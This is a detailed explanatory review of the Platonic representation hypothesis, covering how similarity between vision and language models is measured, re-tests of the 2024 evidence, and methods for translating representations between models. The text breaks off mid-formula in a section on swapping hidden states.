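# The Platonic representation hypothesis: do different AI models converge on one picture of reality?

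## The 2024 paper: its claim, its measure and its evidence

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks, the trained systems behind today's language and image models, come to organise what they have learned in the same way as they grow larger and more capable. This is said to happen even when one network has seen only text and another only pictures, because all their data come from one world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a position paper by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, proposed the idea at the International Conference on Machine Learning. All four were at MIT. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), their conversations began in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when larger networks were clearly doing better at many tasks but nobody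 was sure why.

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In the analogy, the models are the prisoners, their training data are the shadows, and the world that produced the data is outside the cave.

### Representations, modalities and kernels

A *modality* is a kind of data, such as images, text, audio or video. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector a layer produces for a photograph is the network's *representation* of the photograph at that layer. Comparing two networks' vectors entry by entry isn't useful, because they may differ in length, and even when they don't, the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth number in the other.

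Researchers can instead compare how similarly each network represents different inputs. The inner product of two inputs' vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For vectors of equal length, it is large when they point in similar directions. The table of inner products for every pair of inputs is the network's *kernel*. Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same when their kernels are the same. In their example, a text model and an image model agree if the words "apple" and "orange" are as close in the text model as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the image model, and likewise for all other pairs.

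The hypothesis is that the representations of different networks are moving toward one "shared statistical model of reality", whatever the networks' objectives, training data or modalities. Here, "statistical model of reality" means the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, which describes which things happen and how often they happen together.

The idea that successful models end up with similar internals predates the 2024 paper. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, contrasted two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-trained network ends up with its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. This second scenario would hold even if the models shared a distorted picture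 of the world, say because they had all learned from the photographs people choose to post online. Huh and colleagues add that what the strong models share reflects the world behind the data. Most of the 2024 experiments measure how alike models are, which is not yet evidence for the whole hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a similar line between a modest reading, that models share a statistical model of whatever generates the observations, and a metaphysical one about a single underlying reality.

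Comparing models across modalities gives better evidence that they are converging on reality. Two models trained on the same pictures may grow more alike because both are learning the quirks of that dataset. A text model and an image model share no such dataset, so the world is a more plausible source of their agreement. But the agreement could also come from the people who took the photographs and wrote the text, since people tend to record the same sorts of things in both.

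If the hypothesis is true, pictures should help to train language models, and text should help to train vision models. A simple function should be enough to translate one model's representations into another's. Huh and colleagues also expect language models to make false statements less often as they are scaled up, provided the training data are a varied and nearly lossless record of the world.

### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

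To put a number on the agreement between two kernels, Huh and colleagues used the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For images and text they computed it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia:

1. Run the pictures through the vision model and the captions through the language model, and keep the vectors.
2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures whose vectors are closest to its own (so *k*, the number of neighbours, is 10).
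3. For each caption, find the ten closest other captions.
4. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by ten.
5. Average over all 1,024 pairs.

Suppose the vision model's ten neighbours for picture 7 include pictures 12 and 40, the language model's ten for caption 7 include captions 12 and 40, and the lists have no other entries in common. Picture 7 then scores 0.2, because the lists share two of their ten entries, regardless of order. The average score would be 1 if every pair of lists matched completely and 0 if no pair shared an entry.

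Unrelated models would still overlap a little by chance. Each model's list contains ten of 1,023 items, so two random lists share about 0.098 items on average, which gives a score of just under 0.01. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score for independent representations is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the length of each list and *n* is the total number of items.

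The highest score that Huh and colleagues report between a language model and a vision model is 0.16. This is about sixteen times the score expected by chance, but it means the two models share fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Much of the later argument is over which of these facts matters.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keeps the highest alignment score, because nobody knew in advance at which layer a likeness would appear. Gröger and colleagues point out that taking the maximum raises the score even for unrelated networks, and more so when they have more layers. For the language models, the paper averages the vectors of all the word pieces in a caption; the vector of the last piece alone gave no strong signal.

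The choice of score matters more than any of these. The authors first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole kernels and depends mostly on their largest directions of variation. It showed only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. They defend switching to a score based on near neighbours by arguing that CKA counts every pair of items, and that the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates may not be important. They also tried a hybrid that restricts CKA to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. The argument for a local score is sensible, but they adopted one after CKA had given a weak result. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, stress that the link between capability and similarity in the 2024 results is limited to neighbour overlap. Those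 results support a claim about which items sit close together, which is much narrower than the claim that the kernels are converging.

### The experiments

The paper begins by surveying earlier work. Bansal and colleagues had used *model stitching*, which joins the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. The stitched networks lost little accuracy, even when one of the original networks had been trained with labels and the other without. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) identified single units that respond to the same visual concepts in eight vision models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) later found that such units make up a smaller share of larger networks.

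Huh and colleagues then compared 78 image models with one another. They tested how well each model's representations served 19 classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a standard benchmark for transfer. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the neighbour score between models in each group, using 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. Representations were much more alike among models that solved many tasks than among models that solved few.

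The 78 models are less diverse than they might seem, because 49 of them share one small architecture, ResNet-18, and one training method. These 49 differ in the images they learned from, some of which were synthetic. Some of the variety among the weak models may simply reflect training images that have little in common with one another or with photographs. The result fits the Anna Karenina scenario reasonably well, but it has little bearing on whether models converge on a picture of reality itself, because 77 of them learned from images and the other was an untrained network with random weights.

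The Wikipedia test was the new and more important one. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models had learned by classifying images, by filling in hidden patches, by self-supervision without labels (DINOv2), or by matching images to captions (CLIP). The measure of each language model's skill was how well it predicted web text. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly in a straight line with that skill, and larger vision models also matched the language models better. CLIP scored highest, and its score dropped after further training on image classification alone. Both results were to be expected, because CLIP had learned from text as well as images, so they give some reassurance that the similarity measure works.

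The 2024 paper also compared each language model's similarity to DINOv2 with its results on two benchmarks. Performance on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of everyday scenes, rose in line with similarity. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose abruptly among the models most similar to DINOv2. The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect both similarity and performance, so these correlations are weak evidence that resembling a vision model improves a language model's arithmetic. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). The HellaSwag trend continued only partly, and the GSM8K trend did not continue.

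The last experiment tested captions of different lengths, which a language model produced by summarising very detailed image descriptions from a dataset. Longer captions gave higher scores, so some of the distance between text and image models comes from what short captions leave out. The paper's theory gives a reason to expect this.

### Three pressures toward convergence

Why should networks end up alike at all? Huh and colleagues propose three pressures.

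The *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so models that must perform more tasks have fewer ways to differ. This produces convergence only if the tasks draw on common structure and the remaining representations resemble one another, since even a small set can contain two very different representations.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this pressure in a controlled experiment. Park trained small language-style models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only city codes and answers, never coordinates. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in visibly different shapes, with threads for the distance task and a curved sheet for the angle task. Models trained on two or three tasks each were much more alike,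 with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. Park didn't vary the architecture and calls this partial evidence, but the experiment isolates the mechanism, which comparisons of off-the-shelf models can't do.

The *capacity hypothesis* is that bigger models are more likely to reach a shared representation, because a larger space of functions is more likely to contain the best one. This assumes that a single best representation exists, that there are enough data to identify it, and that training can find it. If the models have different objectives, it also assumes that those objectives have similar optima. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) similarly argues that models with more parameters cover more possible behaviours, so two architectures are more likely to have some in common. But this overlap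 doesn't guarantee convergence, because training may never reach the behaviours they share.

A larger model can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make models more likely to differ. The *simplicity bias hypothesis* is meant to explain why they would converge anyway. Deep networks tend toward simple fits even without an explicit penalty on complexity, and the authors argue that this tendency strengthens with size. The argument works only if it does strengthen, and if the simple solution is roughly the same for different architectures. The second condition is less certain, because a function that one architecture computes easily may be hard for another.

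All three pressures would explain an Anna Karenina scenario, in which all well-performing models have similar representations. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" links these representations to the world through the training data. It argues that as a model fits more of the data, it also gets better at capturing the process that generated the data.

### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world and derive what the shared representation would be in it. They offer this as one candidate among others.

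The world is a sequence of separate events. Each event leaves a picture and a sentence, and both are *one-to-one observations*: every event gets its own distinct record and nothing is lost. Now consider how often two records turn up close together in time. Their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares that frequency with chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

A *contrastive learner* is a network that receives pairs of records, some taken from nearby moments and some drawn independently, and has to tell which are which. It does so through the inner product of the two vectors. If a fraction *p* of the pairs are nearby ones, the best possible value for that inner product is the log odds that the pair is a nearby one:

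$$\log \frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second term is the same for every pair. So the ideal learner's kernel is the PMI table plus a constant.

In a simple example, four events each have probability 0.25: a red traffic light, a green traffic light, a stopped car and a moving car. If the red light and the stopped car occur together with probability 0.2, compared with 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 by chance, their PMI is log(0.2/0.0625) = log 3.2. If each event has its own picture and its own sentence, the two pictures also occur together with probability 0.2, as do the two sentences, because a one-to-one observation relabels the events without changing any probabilities. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same kernel, up to a constant, without either seeing the other's data. If the constants also match, the two sets of vectors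 differ by at most a rotation.

Suppose one caption, "a traffic light", covers both lights, and the green light and a stopped car occur together with probability 0.02. The caption has probability 0.5, and it occurs together with "a stopped car" with probability 0.22.

| Pair | Together | By chance | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red light, picture of a stopped car | 0.20 | 0.0625 | log 3.2 ≈ 1.16 |
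| Picture of a green light, picture of a stopped car | 0.02 | 0.0625 | log 0.32 ≈ −1.14 |
| "A traffic light", "a stopped car" | 0.22 | 0.125 | log 1.76 ≈ 0.57 |

The image learner places stopped cars near red lights and far from green ones. The text learner places them at the same middling distance from both, and no amount of data or scale will change this, because the captions don't mention the light's color. Writing "a red traffic light" would restore the difference, as the experiment with longer captions suggests.

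The result has two further conditions. First, vectors with the required inner products must exist, and for some PMI tables they don't. The squared distance between two vectors can't be negative, so the PMI of a pair can't exceed the average of the two events' PMI with themselves. The traffic example fails this test because red lights appear near stopped cars so often that too little probability remains for red lights near other red lights. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists when the world is smooth enough. They admit this condition is somewhat strict and note that convergence may not need an exact fit. Second, the learner must be contrastive. The language models in the Wikipedia test learn by predicting the next piece of text, so for them Huh and colleagues rely on related results rather than this derivation.

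"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its argument on real data with a small study of colour. It counts which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, computes the PMI, and arranges the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI are close together. For text, it uses the vectors that two language models assign to short sentences containing 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly resemble CIELAB, a colour space built so that distances match the differences people perceive. The agreement is striking for such different sources, but the study covers only 20 words, and the image arrangement comes from pixel counts rather than a trained network.

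### What the authors conceded

The first objection that Huh and colleagues raise against themselves is that different modalities can carry different information. Words can't fully convey the sight of a total solar eclipse, and no picture plainly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases, they suggest, similarity will rise only to a cap set by the information the two modalities share, and they leave open whether that cap matters in practice. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors and thinks they are wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia captions and images held very similar information by design, unlike most data.

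The argument also applies only to systems that must do many tasks well. A network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a shortcut detached from reality can work better for a narrow task. Some fields had also not converged by 2024. Robotics, for example, had no standard way to represent the state of the world.

A more awkward possibility is that models resemble one another because their makers do similar things. Developers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored higher on CKA than trained ones, so at least some measured likeness comes from architecture. This result doesn't apply directly to the 0.16 score, because CKA is a different measure, and Gröger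 and colleagues show that width alone can inflate CKA scores.

Huh and colleagues ask whether a score of 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, indicates strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain, but they don't answer. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how high two good models of the same modality score on the same items, and whether the models still share neighbours when there are far more than 1,024 items to choose from.

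## Re-testing the match between vision and language models

Two papers from 2026 re-examined the 2024 result, starting from the same Wikipedia pictures and captions. Gröger and colleagues worked out how much similarity chance alone produces, and Koepke and colleagues tested the models on a far larger pool of items.

### CKA and the scores that chance produces

CKA compares two models' kernels for the same *n* items. Researchers first subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors, so that an offset common to every item doesn't count. They then multiply the matching entries of the two tables, *K* and *L*, add up the products and divide by the overall size of the tables:

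$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating either representation, or rescaling it uniformly, makes no difference.

Unrelated models should ideally score 0, but they don't. Two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so their inner product is small compared with the inner product of each vector with itself. A kernel of such vectors therefore has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated models can have similar kernels merely because every item resembles itself in both.

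Gröger and colleagues show that this baseline is of order *d*/*n*, where *d* is the length of the vectors and *n* is the number of items. For noise that varies equally in all directions, the baseline is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, noise vectors of length 1,024 would score about 0.5, and noise vectors of length 8,192 about 0.89. Vectors from real networks vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the baseline, but it still rose with *d* among real vision models. The chance level of the neighbour score, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on *d*.

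Depth adds to the problem when researchers keep the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. Gröger and colleagues derive a bound on this effect that rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the bound would be only about a quarter larger for the deeper models. But more capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so CKA could rise with capability even if no two models were converging.

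Their correction, which they call null calibration, works by shuffling the pairs:

1. Score the two models on the correctly paired pictures and captions, taking the best pair of layers if that is the number to be reported.
2. Give each picture a random caption and score the models again in exactly the same way, with the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed.
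4. Subtract the threshold from the real score and rescale, so that a perfect match still scores 1. Anything below the threshold becomes 0.

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 falls to (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14. Shuffling destroys the pairing but keeps each model's width, depth and spread, so a score above the threshold is unlikely to be due to chance.

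### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues re-ran the 2024 experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity tracked the language models' capability, before and after the correction.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without each item's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
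| Neighbour score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These numbers describe how similarity changes as language models improve, not how similar the models are. All 204 pairs still beat chance on CKA, so every vision model had some large-scale structure in common with every language model. The tendency for better language models to have more of it mostly went away. A correlation of 0.45 is above zero, though the second row of the table suggests that little of it is real.

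The re-test weakens the 2024 paper less than it seems to, because the paper's case rests on the neighbour score, which barely changed. Gröger and colleagues found the same split when they replaced the pictures with 1,024 videos, although with videos the neighbour score rose with language-model capability only for the two largest video models.

On this basis they propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because models with identical kernels must have identical lists of neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models can have the same neighbour lists but different kernels. For example, both might keep cats, cars and cakes in tight clusters, with the same arrangement inside each cluster, while one puts the cats beside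 the cars and the other puts them beside the cakes.

Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. The evidence for this is weaker, and comes from a version of CKA in which only very close items count as similar. At the narrowest setting, the corrected score fell to about zero. But almost every item at that setting counted as similar only to itself, so the uncorrected scores were all near 1 and there was very little similarity between different items to compare. At the next narrowest setting, agreement was again above chance.

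### Larger galleries

The *gallery* is the set of items a model searches for nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues, who include the hypothesis's critic Alexei Efros, enlarged the 2024 gallery to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

Some fall in agreement is expected as the gallery grows. The nearest match to a photograph of a lighthouse may be the only other lighthouse in a small gallery, but a large one has hundreds, and the two models must agree on which ten are closest. Two models of the same modality face the same difficulty, so they provide a useful comparison. On the million Wikipedia pairs, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time at every gallery size, and two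 DINOv2 models agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Between image and text models, this agreement fell about fiftyfold. Models from one family are more likely to agree because they have so much training in common, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share a training method, also fell far less than agreement between image and text models.

Measured against chance, the match looks better at 15 million than at 1,024. The small gallery's score of 0.135 is about 14 times its chance level, while the large gallery's score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times its chance level. This would be strong evidence for the hypothesis if the surviving matches showed that the models represent similarity in the same way. But most of the examples that Koepke and colleagues inspected were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

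They also checked several less interesting explanations for the fall in scores. The scores still fell when they chose the best layers afresh at each gallery size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Captions of about 480 words, which Google's Gemini model wrote for the million Wikipedia images, raised the scores but didn't stop them falling. Video–text and audio–text pairs showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

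When the neighbourhood grows with the gallery, however, the score stays roughly constant. This was tested at *k* = *n*/100, or 10,000 neighbours in a gallery of a million. The link with language-model capability also depends on *k*. In the million-item gallery, it disappears at *k* = 10 and returns at *k* = 10,000.

This largely settles the apparent conflict with Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the gallery, and the widest neighbourhood they tried, at *k* = 100, is about 10%. They call agreement at this scale local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse, but both groups find that it's real. In larger galleries, it doesn't extend to finer distinctions across modalities. "Local" is misleading for a neighbourhood that would contain 10,000 pictures in a gallery of a million, and the Aristotelian hypothesis needs a stated scale before anyone can call it true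 or false.

In the first version of their abstract, Koepke and colleagues called the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis "fragile". The revised abstract says that image and text models share coarse structure, without evidence that they are converging on one representation. This is more specific and, on these results, more accurate.

### Several captions for one picture

The 2024 theory assumes one-to-one observations, and the data used to test it had one caption for each picture. But in the English part of the Wikipedia dataset, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption.

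Koepke and colleagues tested this with one dataset that has 11 generated captions for each image and another that has 12 generated images for each caption. The neighbour score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, but CKA barely changed on the same data. With the added captions, the neighbour score falls because each caption has ten close paraphrases, which fill the text model's list of neighbours, while the image model has only one copy of the picture and must list other pictures. The lists therefore differ even if the models organise the world identically. Koepke and colleagues treat this result as a flaw in the neighbour score, and it shouldn't count as evidence against convergence.

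An earlier study, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025), handled multiple captions differently and got a better match. It averaged the vectors of several captions for the same picture, or of several pictures for the same caption, before comparing the models. It then measured how well a linear function could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Averaging improved the match, up to about ten captions or seven pictures. It didn't help when captions and pictures were paired at random, so averaging alone doesn't create the match. People wrote only five of the captions for each picture, and the rest were machine paraphrases. Paraphrases add little new information about the picture, so the gain beyond five captions probably came from cancelling out quirks of wording.

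The two results are compatible. Koepke and colleagues treated the extra captions as separate candidates for the list of nearest neighbours, whereas He and colleagues merged them into a single vector. Merging removes what is peculiar to one caption and keeps what they all have in common, so it should help if the modalities share coarse content, whether or not they share the details. Fitting a linear function also makes it possible to give no weight to whatever doesn't match, which isn't possible when comparing neighbour lists.

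He and colleagues do argue for finer agreement. In a dataset where people chose between two images generated from the same prompt, the preferred images matched the prompts better. That may only mean that people prefer images that show what the prompt described.

### Longer captions and unequal information

The natural defence of the hypothesis is that text leaves out some of what images show, which limits how closely language and vision models can match. Huh and colleagues foresaw this limit. If missing detail were the whole problem, better descriptions should fix it.

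Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe pictures from ImageNet in anywhere from one sentence to over 1,000 words. ImageNet is a dataset of images sorted into 1,000 classes. Besides CKA, they used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. A small difference in distance can change a ranking as easily as a large one, so RSA picks up detail that CKA mostly misses. They corrected both measures by shuffling.

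Longer captions brought the language models closer to DINOv2, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. By then the match had reached 83% to 92% of the level between vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA. A further test helps explain the difference between the two measures. When DINOv2 and a language model were reduced to their three largest directions of variation, RSA between them was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when the other directions were restored. RSA between two vision models barely fell in the same test. So the smaller directions contain structure that vision models share but that is arranged differently in the language model.

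Among pictures of the same class, which only finer detail can tell apart, RSA between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a larger share than for all pictures together. This fits the account above badly, because we would expect a smaller share if the models disagreed mainly about fine detail. The gallery test is better evidence on whether they do.

The caption test also qualifies the loss of the CKA trend. On the original Wikipedia pictures, corrected CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the generated captions grew longer, so vision and language models evidently share a good deal of large-scale structure. But Gröger and colleagues found that more capable language models don't share more of it with vision models, at least when they read Wikipedia's short captions.

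This does not entirely refute the defence from missing information, because even 1,000 words leave out most of what is in a photograph. Language models agree closely with one another at every caption length, but they are all given the same caption and so miss the same details. Their agreement therefore can't show that the caption is complete. The test does show that the cap matters in practice and that it remains even with descriptions far longer than people normally write.

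Phillip Isola's public comments predate both re-tests. He told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that half the community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong". He said he and his co-authors were happy with that response. Koepke and colleagues thank him for discussing their disagreements openly.

### Newer language models

The hypothesis also implies that as language models improve, they should keep getting closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line relating benchmark results to the neighbour score for 19 language models from the 2024 paper, then using the line to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line does no better than guessing the newer models' average score, and a negative value means it does worse than guessing the average.

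| Benchmark | *R*², original models | *R*², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues for text prediction and common sense but breaks down on the other four benchmarks, where the newer models score higher than the old ones without coming any closer to DINOv2. ARC is the better test of the trend because the line fit the original models well but doesn't fit the newer ones. The most negative numbers, for mathematics and logic, are weaker evidence because the line fit poorly there to begin with.

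Even the partial successes depend on the choice of metric and models. With CKA or RSA in place of the neighbour score, the line failed on all six benchmarks. It also failed on all six, though only narrowly on Wikitext and HellaSwag, in a separate set of 25 recent models trained only on text prediction, so instruction tuning can't be the sole cause.

This result doesn't establish that convergence has ended. The vision models stayed fixed at four sizes of DINOv2, which may limit how closely any language model can match them. The newer language models were open ones such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 20B, so the check doesn't cover the largest commercial systems. It does show that making language models better at reasoning isn't enough to continue the 2024 trend.

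### Untrained networks

Shuffling removes similarity due to chance, but not the similarity that two networks have even before training because they process the same input in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang tested for this by comparing 14 language models with untrained copies of the same architectures on 800 reasoning problems. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that learning makes models less similar.

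The CKA scores were not corrected for chance, which matters a great deal because there were only 800 problems and the vectors are often several thousand numbers long. Vectors of pure noise with length 3,072, the width of one of the smaller models, would score about 0.79 on the formula given earlier. Untrained networks may also spread their variation over more directions than trained ones, which would inflate their scores more. The difference between 0.864 and 0.612 could therefore be partly or wholly an artefact.

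However, Usama and Chang also report that neighbour overlap was higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance would give about 0.006, so the untrained networks do agree on which problems are alike. They could do this without understanding the problems, because problems from the same benchmark have similar wording and layout, and even random weights preserve some of that similarity.

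The claim that training makes models less alike is harder to accept, because it clearly holds only for the later layers. In the same study, trained models had a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before the answer becomes detectable, which makes those layers about as similar as untrained networks, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.

For comparisons between language models, a high score is weak evidence of shared learning unless untrained networks score much lower on the same items. This result applies less directly to the match between vision and language models, which take different inputs and usually have different architectures. The equivalent control would compare DINOv2 with an untrained language model on the Wikipedia pairs. If captions that share words tend to belong to similar pictures, the untrained model would also beat the shuffled baseline, and part of the 0.16 would not come from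 what language models learn.

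## Moving representations from one model to another

Neighbour scores and CKA measure how similar two models are, but a high score doesn't prove that one model could use the other's vectors. If two models have identical kernels, however, their vectors differ only by a *rotation*, a change of coordinates that preserves all lengths and angles (including mirror reflections).

### From kernels to rotations

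Suppose model A represents a red light as (1, 0) and a green light as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). None of the entries match, but in both models each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the kernels are the same. Rotating A's vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), gives B's vectors.

This works for any number of items in any number of dimensions. The inner products fix the length of every vector and the angle between every two, so the vectors form a rigid shape. Two copies of that shape can differ only in orientation. If one model's vectors have fewer entries, we can pad them with zeros. If the kernels are proportional instead of identical, the shapes also differ by one overall scale factor.

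Real kernels agree only in part, so no rotation fits exactly. Researchers find the best one by a method called *orthogonal Procrustes*. They take items that both models have processed, subtract each model's average vector, and choose the rotation *R* that brings A's vectors *a* closest to B's vectors *b*:

$$\min_{R}\ \sum_i \lVert R\,a_i - b_i\rVert^2$$

A single matrix factorisation gives the best-fitting rotation *R*, with no training. The test is how well *R* works on items left out of the fit. A general linear map can also stretch and shear, and when there are no more items than dimensions it can match almost any two sets of vectors, related or not. A rotation preserves shape, so its success on new items is better evidence that the two models' representations already had the same shape.

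The easiest case is two networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the internal states of such networks differ by what looks like a random rotation. One fitted rotation was enough to transfer *steering vectors* (directions added to a model's internal state to push its output toward a concept) between them. McCann tested a toy model with 104,000 parameters and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and notes in the post *Features of SAEs are universal* that nobody has tried this on models above 10 billion parameters.

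### Translation without paired examples

Procrustes needs pairs of vectors, which come from items that both models have processed. But if two models have the same geometry, we might be able to match their vectors from the shape alone.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with *text embeddings*, single vectors that represent whole passages and that search systems use to find similar texts. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts. It trains a network to map both kinds into a common space and out again. A second network, trained to spot fakes, must be unable to tell a translated vector from a genuine one. A vector sent to the common space and back, or to the other model's space and back, must return to where it started. The translation must also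 preserve the inner products between the texts' vectors.

To score the result, they compared each translated vector with the target model's own vector for the same text. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, reached 0.92 in the main results (the introduction gives a peak of 0.96). The 0.92 comes from an easy case, because both models were built on the same base network, BERT, and the right text could be found every time without translation. Models with different base networks are a better test. Their untranslated vectors had a cosine near 0, and translation raised it to between 0.74 and 0.87. After translation, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. This accuracy is more informative than the cosine, because a baseline that almost never found the right text still reached a cosine of 0.85 for one pair.

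These results don't show that the models' kernels match, since vec2vec is a nonlinear network and can distort the space as well as rotate it. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Between the ordinary text models and CLIP, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Still, using only translated vectors, the researchers recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, so keeping the embedding model secret does not protect a leaked database.

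Matching images with text is much harder. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès, Phillip Isola and colleagues (2026) attempted it with a single rotation and no known image-caption pairs. Their method sorts the images into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, then matches the clusters so that the similarities among the image clusters agree as closely as possible with those among the caption clusters. This gives a rough rotation, which the method refines by alternately estimating which caption belongs to which image and refitting the rotation to those estimates.

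When matching relied on geometry alone, an average of 15.4% of candidates were closer than the true match across 21 pairs of vision and language models. Chance would give 50%, and vec2vec did little better than that. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, gets 0.06%. Geometry is therefore enough to find roughly the right region, but in a set of 10,000 captions, about 1,500 would still rank ahead of the correct one. This fits the coarse match found in tests with larger galleries.

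### Swapping one hidden state

A translated vector can be close to the correct one and still be useless to the model that receives it. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly by replacing part of one language model's internal state with another's.

A language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Earlier work suggests that the early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at the word "Germany", and that later layers use it to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues ran a second model, the donor, on "France" and took its state at that word. They rotated and rescaled this vector, then substituted it for the first model's state at "Germany". If the answer changes to "Paris", the first model has used the donor's representation as its own.

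The full map is

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

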